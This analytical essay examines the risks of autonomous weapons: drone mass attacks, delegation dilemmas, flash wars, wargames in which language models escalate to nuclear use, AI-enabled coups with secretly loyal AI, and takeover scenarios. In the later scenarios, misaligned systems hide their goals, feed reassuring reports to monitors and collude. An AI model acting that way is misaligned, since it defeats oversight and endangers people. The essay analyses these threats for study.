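The arithmetic of a mass attack shows where these disagreements matter. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a group launches 10,000 drones that cost $1,000 each. Defenders stop half of them, and 30 percent of the rest kill one person each:

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1,500 deaths

The drones would cost $10 million in total, or about $6,700 per death. The death toll would be roughly half that of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

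To kill 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, at the same rates would take about 530 million drones and $530 billion.

| | One attack | 1 percent of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 10,000 | 530 million |
| Cost of drones | $10 million | $530 billion |
| Deaths | 1,500 | 80 million |

For a rich armed group, the labour of preparing drones is a bigger obstacle than money. Aum's billion dollars would buy a million drones, which at these rates would kill 150,000 people. Autonomous drones don't need pilots, but people still have to prepare them. If each drone took just one hour to prepare, 10,000 drones would take about five working years, which a dozen people could manage in five months. A million would take 500 working years, and an organisation large enough to do that work is hard to hide. The claim that killing no longer needs manpower is therefore roughly true only of the attack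 itself. A contributor to the online discussion of Choussat's essay, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, concedes that terrorists might still find it easier to drive a truck into a crowd.

States have the people and the money. The United States spends more than $530 billion on its armed forces every year. Production is a tighter limit. Russia aims to build 350,000 aircraft a year by 2035, and at that rate it would take about 1,500 years to build 530 million. A great power that wanted to kill tens of millions of people could do it much faster with the nuclear weapons it already has. Choussat accepts this, and expects small autonomous weapons to matter most to states without nuclear weapons, which could use them to threaten a rival's cities for a fraction of the price. If he is right, more governments could threaten mass killing, though the worst that any government could do would stay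 the same.

The rates would not stay fixed over thousands of attacks, because defenders would have plenty of time to learn. If they stopped 95 percent of the drones instead of half, the attack in the example would kill 150 people. But attacks could also cause deaths indirectly. Choussat thinks most people in a besieged city would die later, because drones still at large would keep food and medical help from reaching them. If four more people died for each direct victim, killing 1 percent of humanity would take about 107 million drones. That is far fewer, but still only a major industrial power could attempt such a campaign.

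Even 80 million deaths would be far from an existential catastrophe. The Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive, and the world's population and economy both grew quickly afterwards. Killing everyone at the rates in the example would take more than 50 billion drones and about $53 trillion, around half of the world's annual output, and the last survivors would be much harder to find than the first victims. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, point out that a direct cause of extinction has to be able to reach everyone. A gamma-ray burst could do that, but small drones with short ranges could not. Russell's own comparison with Kalashnikovs supports the same conclusion, because they have killed millions of people over several decades and helped to wreck some countries but have never threatened humanity as a whole.

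### Why machines might make war easier to start

Autonomous weapons might also make wars between states more frequent and harder to control. Governments could start more wars because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Commanders could hand decisions to software because it is faster, and each side's software could then react to the other's in ways nobody planned. Scharre, who dismissed *Slaughterbots*, takes the dangers of this speed seriously.

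In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) give the fullest argument that autonomous weapons make war more likely by reducing the attacker's casualties. Voters object when their soldiers die, so a government that sends machines instead faces less opposition at home to attacking a much weaker country. Between equals, sending machines makes small clashes more likely, any of which can escalate. The researchers assume for the sake of argument that the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Their conclusion still follows because the risk comes from the attacker losing fewer soldiers, not from the weapons making mistakes, and better weapons increase it.

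Total deaths can rise even if each war kills fewer people, because wars may become more frequent. If machines cut the deaths in an average war from 10,000 to 3,000, the total rises once wars become more than about 3.3 times as frequent. Nobody has good evidence on whether the frequency of wars would increase that much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect the weaker side to change its methods. If the attacker has no soldiers to kill, the weaker side may turn to terrorism against the attacker's civilians, which is one way robot wars could lead to the mass attacks described above.

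Two facts about the war in Ukraine count against this argument. First, drones have not spared soldiers. The war uses more drones than any other and is still very bloody, and Choussat attributes 80 percent of the casualties to drone strikes. Second, cheap drones have helped the defender by destroying expensive ships and vehicles that the larger power relied on. Russia lost a third of its fleet to a country without a navy, and a government that expects such losses has a new reason not to attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are probably right about wars in which only one side has these weapons. If both sides have them, wars could become more or less frequent.

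Wars may also become harder to end. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Scharre said that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end, because only suffering creates the political pressure to stop. A government that loses only machines can keep replacing them until it runs short of money or components, which is a reason to expect longer wars but not endless ones.

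### The pressure to delegate

Many American officers say they want a human to approve each attack. Scharre recalls that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, worried about what the United States should do if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions.

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval or delegate to software. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

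| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. A does better by delegating in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by keeping human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without malice or stupidity if both sides believe that the slower army loses.

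Repetition can change the result. Suppose the states make this choice every year and each threatens to delegate forever if the other ever does. Delegating now gains one point this year (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3). If *d* is the weight a state gives to next year relative to this year, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the one-point gain when *d* is at least one half. So two governments that care moderately about the future could both keep human approval. But the threat works only if each can see what the other has done, and Scharre points out that whether a state has delegated depends on its software and operating procedures, which outsiders can't count as they count missile silos. The threat also has little effect on a state that expects to lose a war this month, because that state gives the future very little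 weight.

The payoffs are debatable. If software makes enough mistakes, delegating first might bring 2 points instead of 4, and then neither state would want to go first. Scharre suggests that launching nuclear weapons is such a case, because a country that thinks automation is unwise will keep humans in charge whatever its rivals do. If delegation on both sides made disaster so likely that each got 0, a state whose rival had already delegated would do better to hold back and get 1 point. The prisoner's dilemma fits best where speed decides the outcome and errors do little harm, as in shooting down missiles at sea, and fits badly where a single error could start a nuclear war.

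### The flash crash and the flash war

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Automated trading contributed to the speed of this "flash crash". Programs reacted to falling prices by selling or withdrawing from the market, which pushed prices down further and set off more reactions. Scharre asks whether opposing military systems could produce a "flash war" in the same way. For example, one side's drones might move to cover a gap, and the other side's software might classify the movement as an attack and fire. The first side's software would then correctly classify the fire as an attack. Each program would have worked as intended, but neither army could have tested for the result because neither had access to the other's software.

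The analogy with stock trading understates the danger of war in one important respect. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, and in 2010 they could cancel the most extreme trades afterwards. Armies have no common referee who can halt the fighting, and deaths cannot be reversed. Trading firms also share an interest in a working market, while enemies try to confuse each other's machines.

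But the analogy also exaggerates the speed of war. A trade takes a fraction of a second, while missiles and drones need time to reach their targets. Scharre himself estimates that a missile exchange might last several hours and a ground invasion at least days. Drones also run out, and a drone that hits the wrong truck cannot go on to bomb a capital. For a border clash to become a general war, someone usually has to commit more forces, and leaders normally have hours or days to refuse. Scharre makes an exception for cyberspace, where attacks can disable infrastructure in seconds. He suggests that war on land and at sea might become too fast for humans to control in 30 or 40 years.

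People who receive a nuclear warning already have very little time to judge whether it is real. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw his computers show five American missiles on their way. He knew that the satellite system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radar detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

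Scharre doubts that a machine would have questioned its own sensors. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that a modern language model might well have reasoned as Petrov did, and Scharre conceded that it might. He still questions the reliability of such a system, because nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, so nobody can train a system on real examples or measure how often it would be right. Human officers also lack this experience, and Petrov's one good decision is weak evidence of how the average officer would have done.

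### Wargames with language models

Since 2024 researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early experiments. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the kind of game used above for delegation. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents.

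Payne, who teaches at King's College London, then built a more elaborate simulation of a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only descriptions of them, without numbers showing their order. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a harsher one, and only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

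Counting both sides of the games against copies, each model made 14 appearances. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

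No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 chose it deliberately. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule, which raised its already extreme choices to the maximum, but in some footnotes he describes all-out war as the model's own choice.

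GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every match against the other models. With one, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won three quarters of those matches. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, because each deadline was part of a particular story.

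These rates are not estimates of how often AI would start a nuclear war. Each model made 14 appearances, so a rate of 7 percent reflects a single game. The models had reason to treat the exercise as a contest because each game ended with a winner. Payne also gave one of the two states a leader who liked taking risks. No humans played the same game for comparison, and real leaders risk dying in the wars they start. The models were also playing national leaders, a very different job from steering a drone.

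A simulation can still show that a safeguard fails, and these games are clear evidence that the models' training does not make them refuse to use nuclear weapons, at least simulated ones. The change in GPT-5.2 also matters for testing, because an evaluator who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged it the most restrained of the three models and been badly wrong about the games with deadlines. These findings bear most directly on software that advises commanders, which Payne says defence ministries are already exploring. The same tendency could cause a real escalation only if such software were deployed and a commander followed its advice.

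### Whether the harm would last

Mass attacks and fast wars do not by themselves cause permanent harm. After an attack on a city, survivors rebuild and defenders adapt. In Choussat's worst case, cheap swarms become available to everyone, many governments can besiege each other's cities, and tension is constant and extreme. People might avoid crowds and spend heavily on barriers and interceptors, and if this went on for decades, their lives would be worse. It would become an existential catastrophe only if defences never caught up and the losses went far beyond fear and expense. The harm could more plausibly become permanent if a frightened public accepted a ruler who promised security and kept control of the weapons.

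A war fought with conventional autonomous weapons would probably end when one side ran out of weapons or gave up. Vold and Harris conclude that such weapons threaten humanity's survival only indirectly, through a chain of events that might include political disruption, failing states and mass murder. They see the dangers as similar to those of nuclear weapons, and think autonomous weapons could worsen a nuclear crisis. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise donors, treats the weapons as a "threat multiplier" for war between great powers and nuclear war. It ranks these strategic risks above the scenario in *Slaughterbots*, and says that most large organisations in the field have focused on humanitarian issues instead.

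Military AI could make nuclear war more likely in several ways. A conventional war might escalate. Better surveillance might also let one side find the other's hidden submarines and mobile launchers, so that a first strike would start to look possible. Scharre thinks a successful disarming strike is extremely unlikely, because the attacker would have to locate almost every weapon at the same moment. But fear of one could make a government build more missiles or launch early, and he believes that China's nuclear build-up is partly a response to American technology. Vold and Harris add that a state could react to AI capabilities its rival does not have. A government might also deliberately automate retaliation. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggests that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans have less control.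 That would give a government a reason to automate even if it considered the machines less reliable than its officers.

The existential risk is the product of several probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that autonomous weapons raise the chance of a great-power war this century by 4 percentage points, that one such war in four becomes a large nuclear war, and that one large nuclear war in ten permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved. The added risk is 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Someone who thought that half of all large nuclear wars would have permanent effects would get one in 200. Vold and Harris report that experts give human extinction from nuclear war a fairly low probability, since most of the danger would come from uninhabitable land and scarce resources in the years after the explosions. The most uncertain number may therefore be the chance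 that the damage is permanent, which depends on how well survivors could feed themselves and rebuild and has little to do with autonomous weapons.

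## How a small group could rule without human soldiers

The argument that machines would free rulers from depending on soldiers and police runs as follows:

1. A ruler needs many people to fight and police.
2. Those people can refuse orders, and sometimes they do.
3. Rulers who expect refusals hold back from some orders they would otherwise give.
4. Machines could do the same work without refusing.
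5. A ruler with enough machines could therefore give orders that human forces would have refused.

There is good historical evidence that soldiers sometimes refuse orders. The claim that rulers hold back is harder to check, because an order they never gave usually leaves no record. The claim about machines is still mostly a forecast, since human crews control even the drones and ground robots that hold parts of Ukraine's front line.

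### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Security forces stood ready at the central station to break it up. *October 9, 1989*, an account by Runde Ecke, Leipzig's museum of the secret police, says the local police chief suggested a retreat because the crowd was so large.

His forces were also short of men. The government had called out the factory militia, armed units of workers who trained part-time. According to the German history website Chronik der Mauer, only one battalion arrived at full strength, and five smaller units had between 40.2 and 58.3 percent of their men. Half the men had stayed at home or changed sides. The Stasi-Mediathek archive holds a secret police assessment of the militia around the country, *Einschätzung der Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen bei der Aktion "Jubiläum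 40"*, written two weeks later. According to the archive's summary, members did not want to fight their own people and were leaving the party in large numbers. This was not a mutiny, and the police did turn up. Nobody knows whether they would have fired, but a commander facing 70,000 people with half his militia missing had good reason not to order them to.

In August 1991, eight senior officials in Moscow tried to take power from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Their generals brought tanks into the city as ordered, and officers planned an attack on the White House, the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Accounts differ on why the attack never happened. The usual explanation, given in the Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later*, is that the KGB's elite Alpha squad refused to storm the building. Time's *Postmortem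 Anatomy of A Coup* reports two others. Some American officials credited the near-defection of a general named Lebed. In another version, the commanders of the air force and the airborne troops refused to order an attack.

Officers had good reason to claim such refusals once the coup had failed, and the air force commander became defence minister within days. The airborne commander later testified that he had thought the plan dubious but had not said so. The previous defence minister, who had joined the plot, called off the troops after hearing how large the crowd was. The officers seem to have been willing to move troops but very reluctant to use them against civilians.

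In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to carry out the martial law order in Beijing. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is a transcript of his court-martial, which Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates to March 1990. Xu told the judges that sending armed troops against civilians would lead to chaos and bloodshed, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. The army went in without him and killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates.

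So a refusal stops an order only if the ruler can't find enough other people to carry it out. Human soldiers have taken part in many massacres far larger than the one in Beijing. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a protection that has often failed, and the loss would be greatest in countries where soldiers would have refused.

### Whether mass armies won people the vote

The number of soldiers a ruler needs has changed with technology before. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made it possible to field and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less desirable in the late twentieth. The French Revolution made little difference to how many people states mobilised, although historians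 often credit it with creating the mass army. Their findings support the claim that machines could again change how many people a ruler needs.

According to one theory, mass armies also brought political rights, because a government that conscripts millions of people has to offer them something in return, such as the vote or a pension. Scheve and Stasavage have argued in other work that mobilisation for the world wars helped bring in heavy taxes on the rich, because voters thought the wealthy should also make sacrifices. Their evidence on taxes doesn't establish that conscription produced the vote or the welfare state.

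Mass armies and political rights have not always gone together. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war, and the Soviet Union raised an enormous army without allowing free elections. Industry and trade unions also grew in the same period as mass armies, so their effects are hard to separate. Most importantly, rich democracies kept both the vote and the welfare state after their armies shrank. But their governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and the remaining soldiers were still citizens, so military service was probably only one of several supports for political rights.

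### How many machines it takes

An army can lose its power to refuse orders long before machines replace every soldier. Suppose a ruler needs at least 60 of 100 units to obey an order, and each human unit independently obeys with probability one half. On average 50 units will obey, and the chance that at least 60 do is only about 3 percent.

Now suppose that machines which always obey replace 20 of the units. The ruler needs 40 of the remaining 80 human units, which is exactly the average number that obey, and the chance of success rises to 54 percent. With 40 machine units, the ruler needs only 20 of 60 human units and succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. In general, with *m* machine units:

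P(success) = P(at least 60 − *m* of the 100 − *m* human units obey)

The chance rises so quickly because each replacement reduces the number of human units the ruler needs by one, but reduces the number that will obey by only half a unit on average.

In practice, refusals are correlated, because soldiers watch each other and a unit that sees its neighbours go home is more likely to go home too. One way to model this is to assume that the whole army shares a mood, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each human unit obeys with probability 0.8 if the mood is favourable and 0.2 if it is not. In the extreme case, where refusals are perfectly correlated, either every human unit obeys or none does.

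| Machine units | Human units needed | Success if units decide independently | Success with a shared mood | Success if all obey or none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 100 | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 40 of 80 | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 20 of 60 | over 99% | 51% | 50% |
| 50 | 10 of 50 | over 99% | 78% | 50% |
| 60 | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When soldiers influence each other's decisions, a ruler without machines does much better than 3 percent, because obedience spreads as well as refusal. But the first 40 machine units then make almost no difference, so the result that 20 machines are enough to change the outcome holds only if soldiers decide independently. In both cases, human refusal stops mattering at 60 machine units, when 40 percent of the army is still human.

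Machines could also make soldiers more willing to obey, because an officer who expects the ruler to win anyway has little to gain by refusing. If the machines raised each human unit's probability of obeying from 0.5 to 0.6, the ruler's chance of success would rise to 54 percent, even if the machines did none of the soldiers' work. But soldiers could also refuse because they expected to be replaced next.

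The number 60 is arbitrary, and seizing office can take far fewer people. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. Holding a country against years of protests in many cities takes many more people, as does carrying out a massacre like the one the Leipzig police chief avoided.

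### How a few people could get control of the machines

The most detailed account of how a small group could rule without human soldiers is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, which surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers completely.

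Human officials and soldiers have loyalties of their own, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey a single leader. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because many people would insist that military AI follow the law. It could still happen if a government buys robot soldiers in haste, even if nobody is planning a coup at the time. In one scenario from Forethought's report, a government buys them during a confrontation with a rival, and the head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, demands that they obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict.

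An AI system's loyalty could also be hidden. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation does the same to the next, and years later one of them designs the software for an army's robots, which pass every test and then obey him. Forethought distinguishes this from a simple backdoor, which triggers a fixed behaviour on a rare input. A secretly loyal system would pursue its controller's interests even in situations nobody had planned for.

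Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. Secretly altering a leading AI system would currently take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. It is uncertain whether detection will keep up. Auditors can test a model on any input, examine its internal workings and search its training data. But they may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and the company may refuse them access.

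A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. Anyone with exclusive access to that many could direct more work on weapons and hacking than everyone else in the world combined. These three dangers lead to several paths to power:

| Path | Whether the state already needs a machine army | What the plotters do |
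|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Yes | A leader orders the machines to seize the government |
| Hidden loyalty | Yes | The secret controller gives the order instead |
| Hacking | Yes | Attackers disable some machines and take over others |
| Secret build-up | No | A company or official has robots make a private arsenal |
| Conventional coup or gradual power grab | No | AI plans campaigns, finds legal loopholes or misleads officers |

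Private armies are usually hard to hide because hundreds of people know about them, a problem the secret build-up would avoid. In Forethought's scenario, a company with its own robots and factories makes a swarm of tiny drones when the government tries to break up the company. In a scenario for a more conventional coup, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army uses, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In the calculation above, this shifts the mood of every unit in the same direction without replacing any soldiers.

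These scenarios are illustrations, and Forethought does not estimate how likely each one is. Most of them require one group to have much better AI than its government or competitors, so they are less plausible if several companies keep their AI at a similar level. However, a head of state who simply demands obedience would not need a lead in AI.

Machine armies might also make rulers less secure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator could use loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings, but that automated armies could also make coups more likely. Insiders could insert instructions, and a cyberattack can give the attacker control of the weapons instead of just disabling them. A ruler might therefore be safe from the public but vulnerable to a few rivals with access to the control systems. A coup could make little difference to the public, because the next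 ruler would command the same machines.

### What could still stop such a ruler

Machines need people to repair, fuel and arm them, and those people could refuse too. This is a serious obstacle today, because a drone may last for only one flight and depend on parts from several countries. But a technician's refusal takes effect more slowly than a soldier's. If robots can run for a month without servicing, technicians who stop work on the day of a massacre are too late to prevent it. A ruler can also stockpile parts, and a few thousand technicians are easier to pay well and watch closely than an army. Forethought assumes that robots will eventually do this work as well. It cites a rough estimate that the running cost of a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. If robots do take over the work, the need for human technicians will only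 have delayed the danger.

Rival services with their own machines would be a stronger obstacle. A navy whose robots answer to an admiral could oppose an army whose robots answer to a general. Rulers have long divided their forces to protect themselves against coups. Division gives less protection against a head of state who lawfully commands every service. It could also fail if all the services use software from one company, since one flaw or hidden loyalty might affect them all. If the division holds, the services' machines could end up fighting each other in a civil war.

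Generals who expect to lose their commands might stop a ruler from replacing soldiers with machines, because they would still have human troops during the transition. A ruler who openly bought machines for that purpose would risk a coup. But each purchase could look like an ordinary response to a foreign army that was also buying machines, and no single purchase would need to threaten every general.

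Armed citizens could make occupation difficult, especially if they had cheap drones of their own, but unarmed crowds would lose much of their power. The marchers in Leipzig could not have defeated the security forces in a battle, and they succeeded partly because commanders did not want a massacre. Machines would fire on a crowd when ordered to, unless someone had designed them to refuse.

Foreign governments could arm the opposition, invade or refuse to sell spare parts. But they have often tolerated dictators, and an invasion is very unlikely if the ruler has nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might be safer if each insisted that its adversaries keep humans in control of their armed forces. This would give foreign governments a reason to defend a check that a dictator wants to remove, but they would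 need some way to verify that humans were still in control.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Developers choose how obedient to make military AI, and they could train it to refuse to take part in a coup. Forethought recommends training it to follow the law and reject orders to break it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to respond to any domestic uprising. Militaries could require several officers to approve the use of large groups of weapons, and engineers could add an off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

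Such machines could be better than soldiers in some ways. They would not fear a court-martial like Xu's or go along with an order because everyone else had. But copies of the same software would tend to make the same mistake, whereas a human army contains people who disagree. An argument that persuaded one robot to support a coup would probably persuade all of them, as in the last column of the table on obedience.

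The difficulty is deciding what counts as unlawful. Suppose a president dissolves parliament, a court forbids it, and the president produces a legal opinion that overrides the court. A robot has to decide whom to obey, and most of its information may come from the president. Soldiers would probably reject a far-fetched loophole, but a system trained to follow the letter of the law might accept it. The president could even use a more capable AI to search for arguments the robot would accept.

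Forethought considers three ways the machines could settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each. If they follow what the people who wrote their rules intended, those people gain enormous power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could seize power. If they rely on their own reading of the rules, somebody may find a reading that permits a coup. The report's main advice is to test the machines on as many strange cases as possible before deploying them. That would catch many errors, but the tests can't cover every constitutional crisis.

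Armies also have a reason to resist such designs. According to Forethought, they currently build AI to follow instructions and leave legal judgements to human operators. A weapon that can refuse orders might do so during a battle, and an enemy might learn to trigger a refusal. Even a well-designed ability to refuse lasts only until someone changes the software. A ruler who wants obedient soldiers has to find or train thousands of new ones, but could make every robot obedient with one update. The safeguard therefore depends on laws and on people outside the ruler's control who can block that update.

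### From one country to the whole world

A dictator with a machine army would disempower most people in one country, at least while the regime lasted, but that falls far short of disempowering humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power is not enough for permanent disempowerment, which also requires the means of correction to fail.

A group that seized power in one country might then take over the world by conquest. Forethought suggests that very rapid progress could make the country with the best AI so dominant that whoever took power there could control the rest of the world. The country's lead would have to be large and last long enough to use, and nuclear-armed rivals would have strong reasons to act before it became decisive.

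The other way is for similar regimes to arise in many countries. Suppose each of ten major powers has a one-in-four chance of coming under machine-enforced rule this century. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all ten doing so would be about one in a million. But governments buy similar weapons and copy each other's methods, and if the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the probability would be one in four. The actual probability is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has the evidence to say where.

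Machine-enforced rule would also have to last. Suppose an ordinary dictatorship has a 4 percent chance of ending each year, and half of that chance comes from its own forces refusing to defend it or turning against it. If machines removed that half, the regime would have an even chance of surviving for about 34 years, instead of about 17. Foreign wars, the ruler's death and quarrels among his associates could still end it. Forethought argues that a ruler could reduce these risks too, by replacing even close allies with AI and leaving it to pursue his goals far into the future. He would then depend entirely on AI systems to keep doing what he wanted.

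## How AI systems could come to hold armed force themselves

A government that relies on machines for armed force is safe only while the machines obey it. AI systems could come to hold that force gradually or suddenly. In the gradual version, states grow so dependent on automated defence that they can't withdraw it without losing to a rival. This can happen even if every system does what its designers intended. In the sudden version, misaligned systems that already run the weapons, or can take control of them, turn them on people.

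### Why a state might be unable to withdraw its machines

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the gradual loss of human authority to AI the "erosion of control". Competition pushes people to delegate to AI. Each step saves time or money, and nobody has to decide to give up authority. Dependence then makes the change hard to reverse, because people need more AI to keep up with the pace it sets, and they lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, a military that gave up AI would be no match for one that kept it.

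The earlier game between two rival states showed why a government might hand decisions to software. Erosion of control concerns a government that has already done so and regrets it. Suppose AI runs its air defence, and the government comes to believe that the system has a 2 percent chance each year of doing something disastrous. Rebuilding a defence run by people would take three years, during which the yearly chance of a crushing attack by a rival would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. Assume that both disasters are equally bad, and that the danger from the AI ends as soon as the government begins to withdraw it.

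Over those three years, withdrawing the AI carries a 27 percent risk of disaster, compared with about 9 percent for keeping it. Withdrawing is safer only over a period of at least fifteen years, and few governments look that far ahead. If the rival withdrew its own AI at the same time, the extra danger might never arise, so the trap depends on distrust between states as well as on technology.

A country can depend on a system without being controlled by it, as modern countries depend on their power grids. Chin and colleagues offer a way to tell the two apart, arguing that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If the same software shows an air defence commander what is in the sky, recommends a response and transmits the order, the commander has no independent way to check any of it, so their approval is a formality. Chin and colleagues also point out that people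 can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A defence minister who can't follow what the drones are doing might still decide whether to go to war, when to stop and whose software to buy. People would be disempowered only if they lost those decisions too.

This is still a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for it but don't measure how dependent any military has become, and the forces fighting in Ukraine still rely on human crews. They also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into command, because military strength increasingly requires it. The pressure to adopt the technology must be strong if people who warn about dependence still advise governments to do so.

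### The premises of a sudden takeover

The sudden version needs five things to be true:

1. AI systems direct a large share of armed force, or can take charge of it.
2. Their goals conflict with people's.
3. They hide the conflict, or people notice it and fail to stop them.
4. Separate systems act together, or at least don't defend people against each other.
5. People can't retake control.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional account by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the end of 2027, a misaligned American system called Agent-5 could attempt a coup but waits, because people could probably still switch it off. In 2028 it persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. The commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop.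 Both countries set up special zones where AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month.

The following year, the two countries' AI systems propose a treaty under which a single successor replaces both systems. The successor serves the goals of the two AI systems, though the treaty looks like a diplomatic triumph. In 2030 the successor kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

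Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of advanced AI, described a simpler course of events to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). Rival states that distrust each other rapidly build largely automated militaries. Then a government gives an order and its forces ignore it. Shulman thinks people would have lost control well before then. Developers train, monitor and correct AI with software, so a system that took over the computers running that software could keep sending reassuring reports while people went on building robots for it.

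### Drones that recognise trucks and agents that make plans

AI directs very little armed force today, mostly through software that could not attempt a takeover. A small self-targeting drone runs a classifier, a program that takes in a camera image and returns a category such as "truck". Other code then steers the drone towards the object. The classifier can mislabel a bus as a truck, but it has no aims or plans, so even a million such drones could not conspire. A general AI agent, by contrast, is usually a language model connected to other software. It receives a goal in words, plans how to achieve it, and carries out the plan by writing code, sending messages and operating other programs.

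| | Classifier on a small drone | General agent in planning or command |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Camera images | Reports, maps, messages, data from other systems |
| Produces | A category and its position in the image | Plans, code, orders |
| Goals of its own | None | Possible, if training went wrong |
| Typical serious failure | Hits the wrong object | Pursues the wrong goal with many weapons |
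| Cooperation with other systems | Only as designed | Open-ended, in ordinary language |

The risk of a takeover therefore depends less on how many autonomous weapons exist than on how many get their targets or software from a general agent, since that agent could misdirect thousands of simple drones. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for reaching an operator, so neither a person nor an AI could have redirected it by radio in flight. To misdirect it, an agent would have had to change the drone's instructions before launch. Drones with a radio link are easier to hijack in flight, but people can also call them back.

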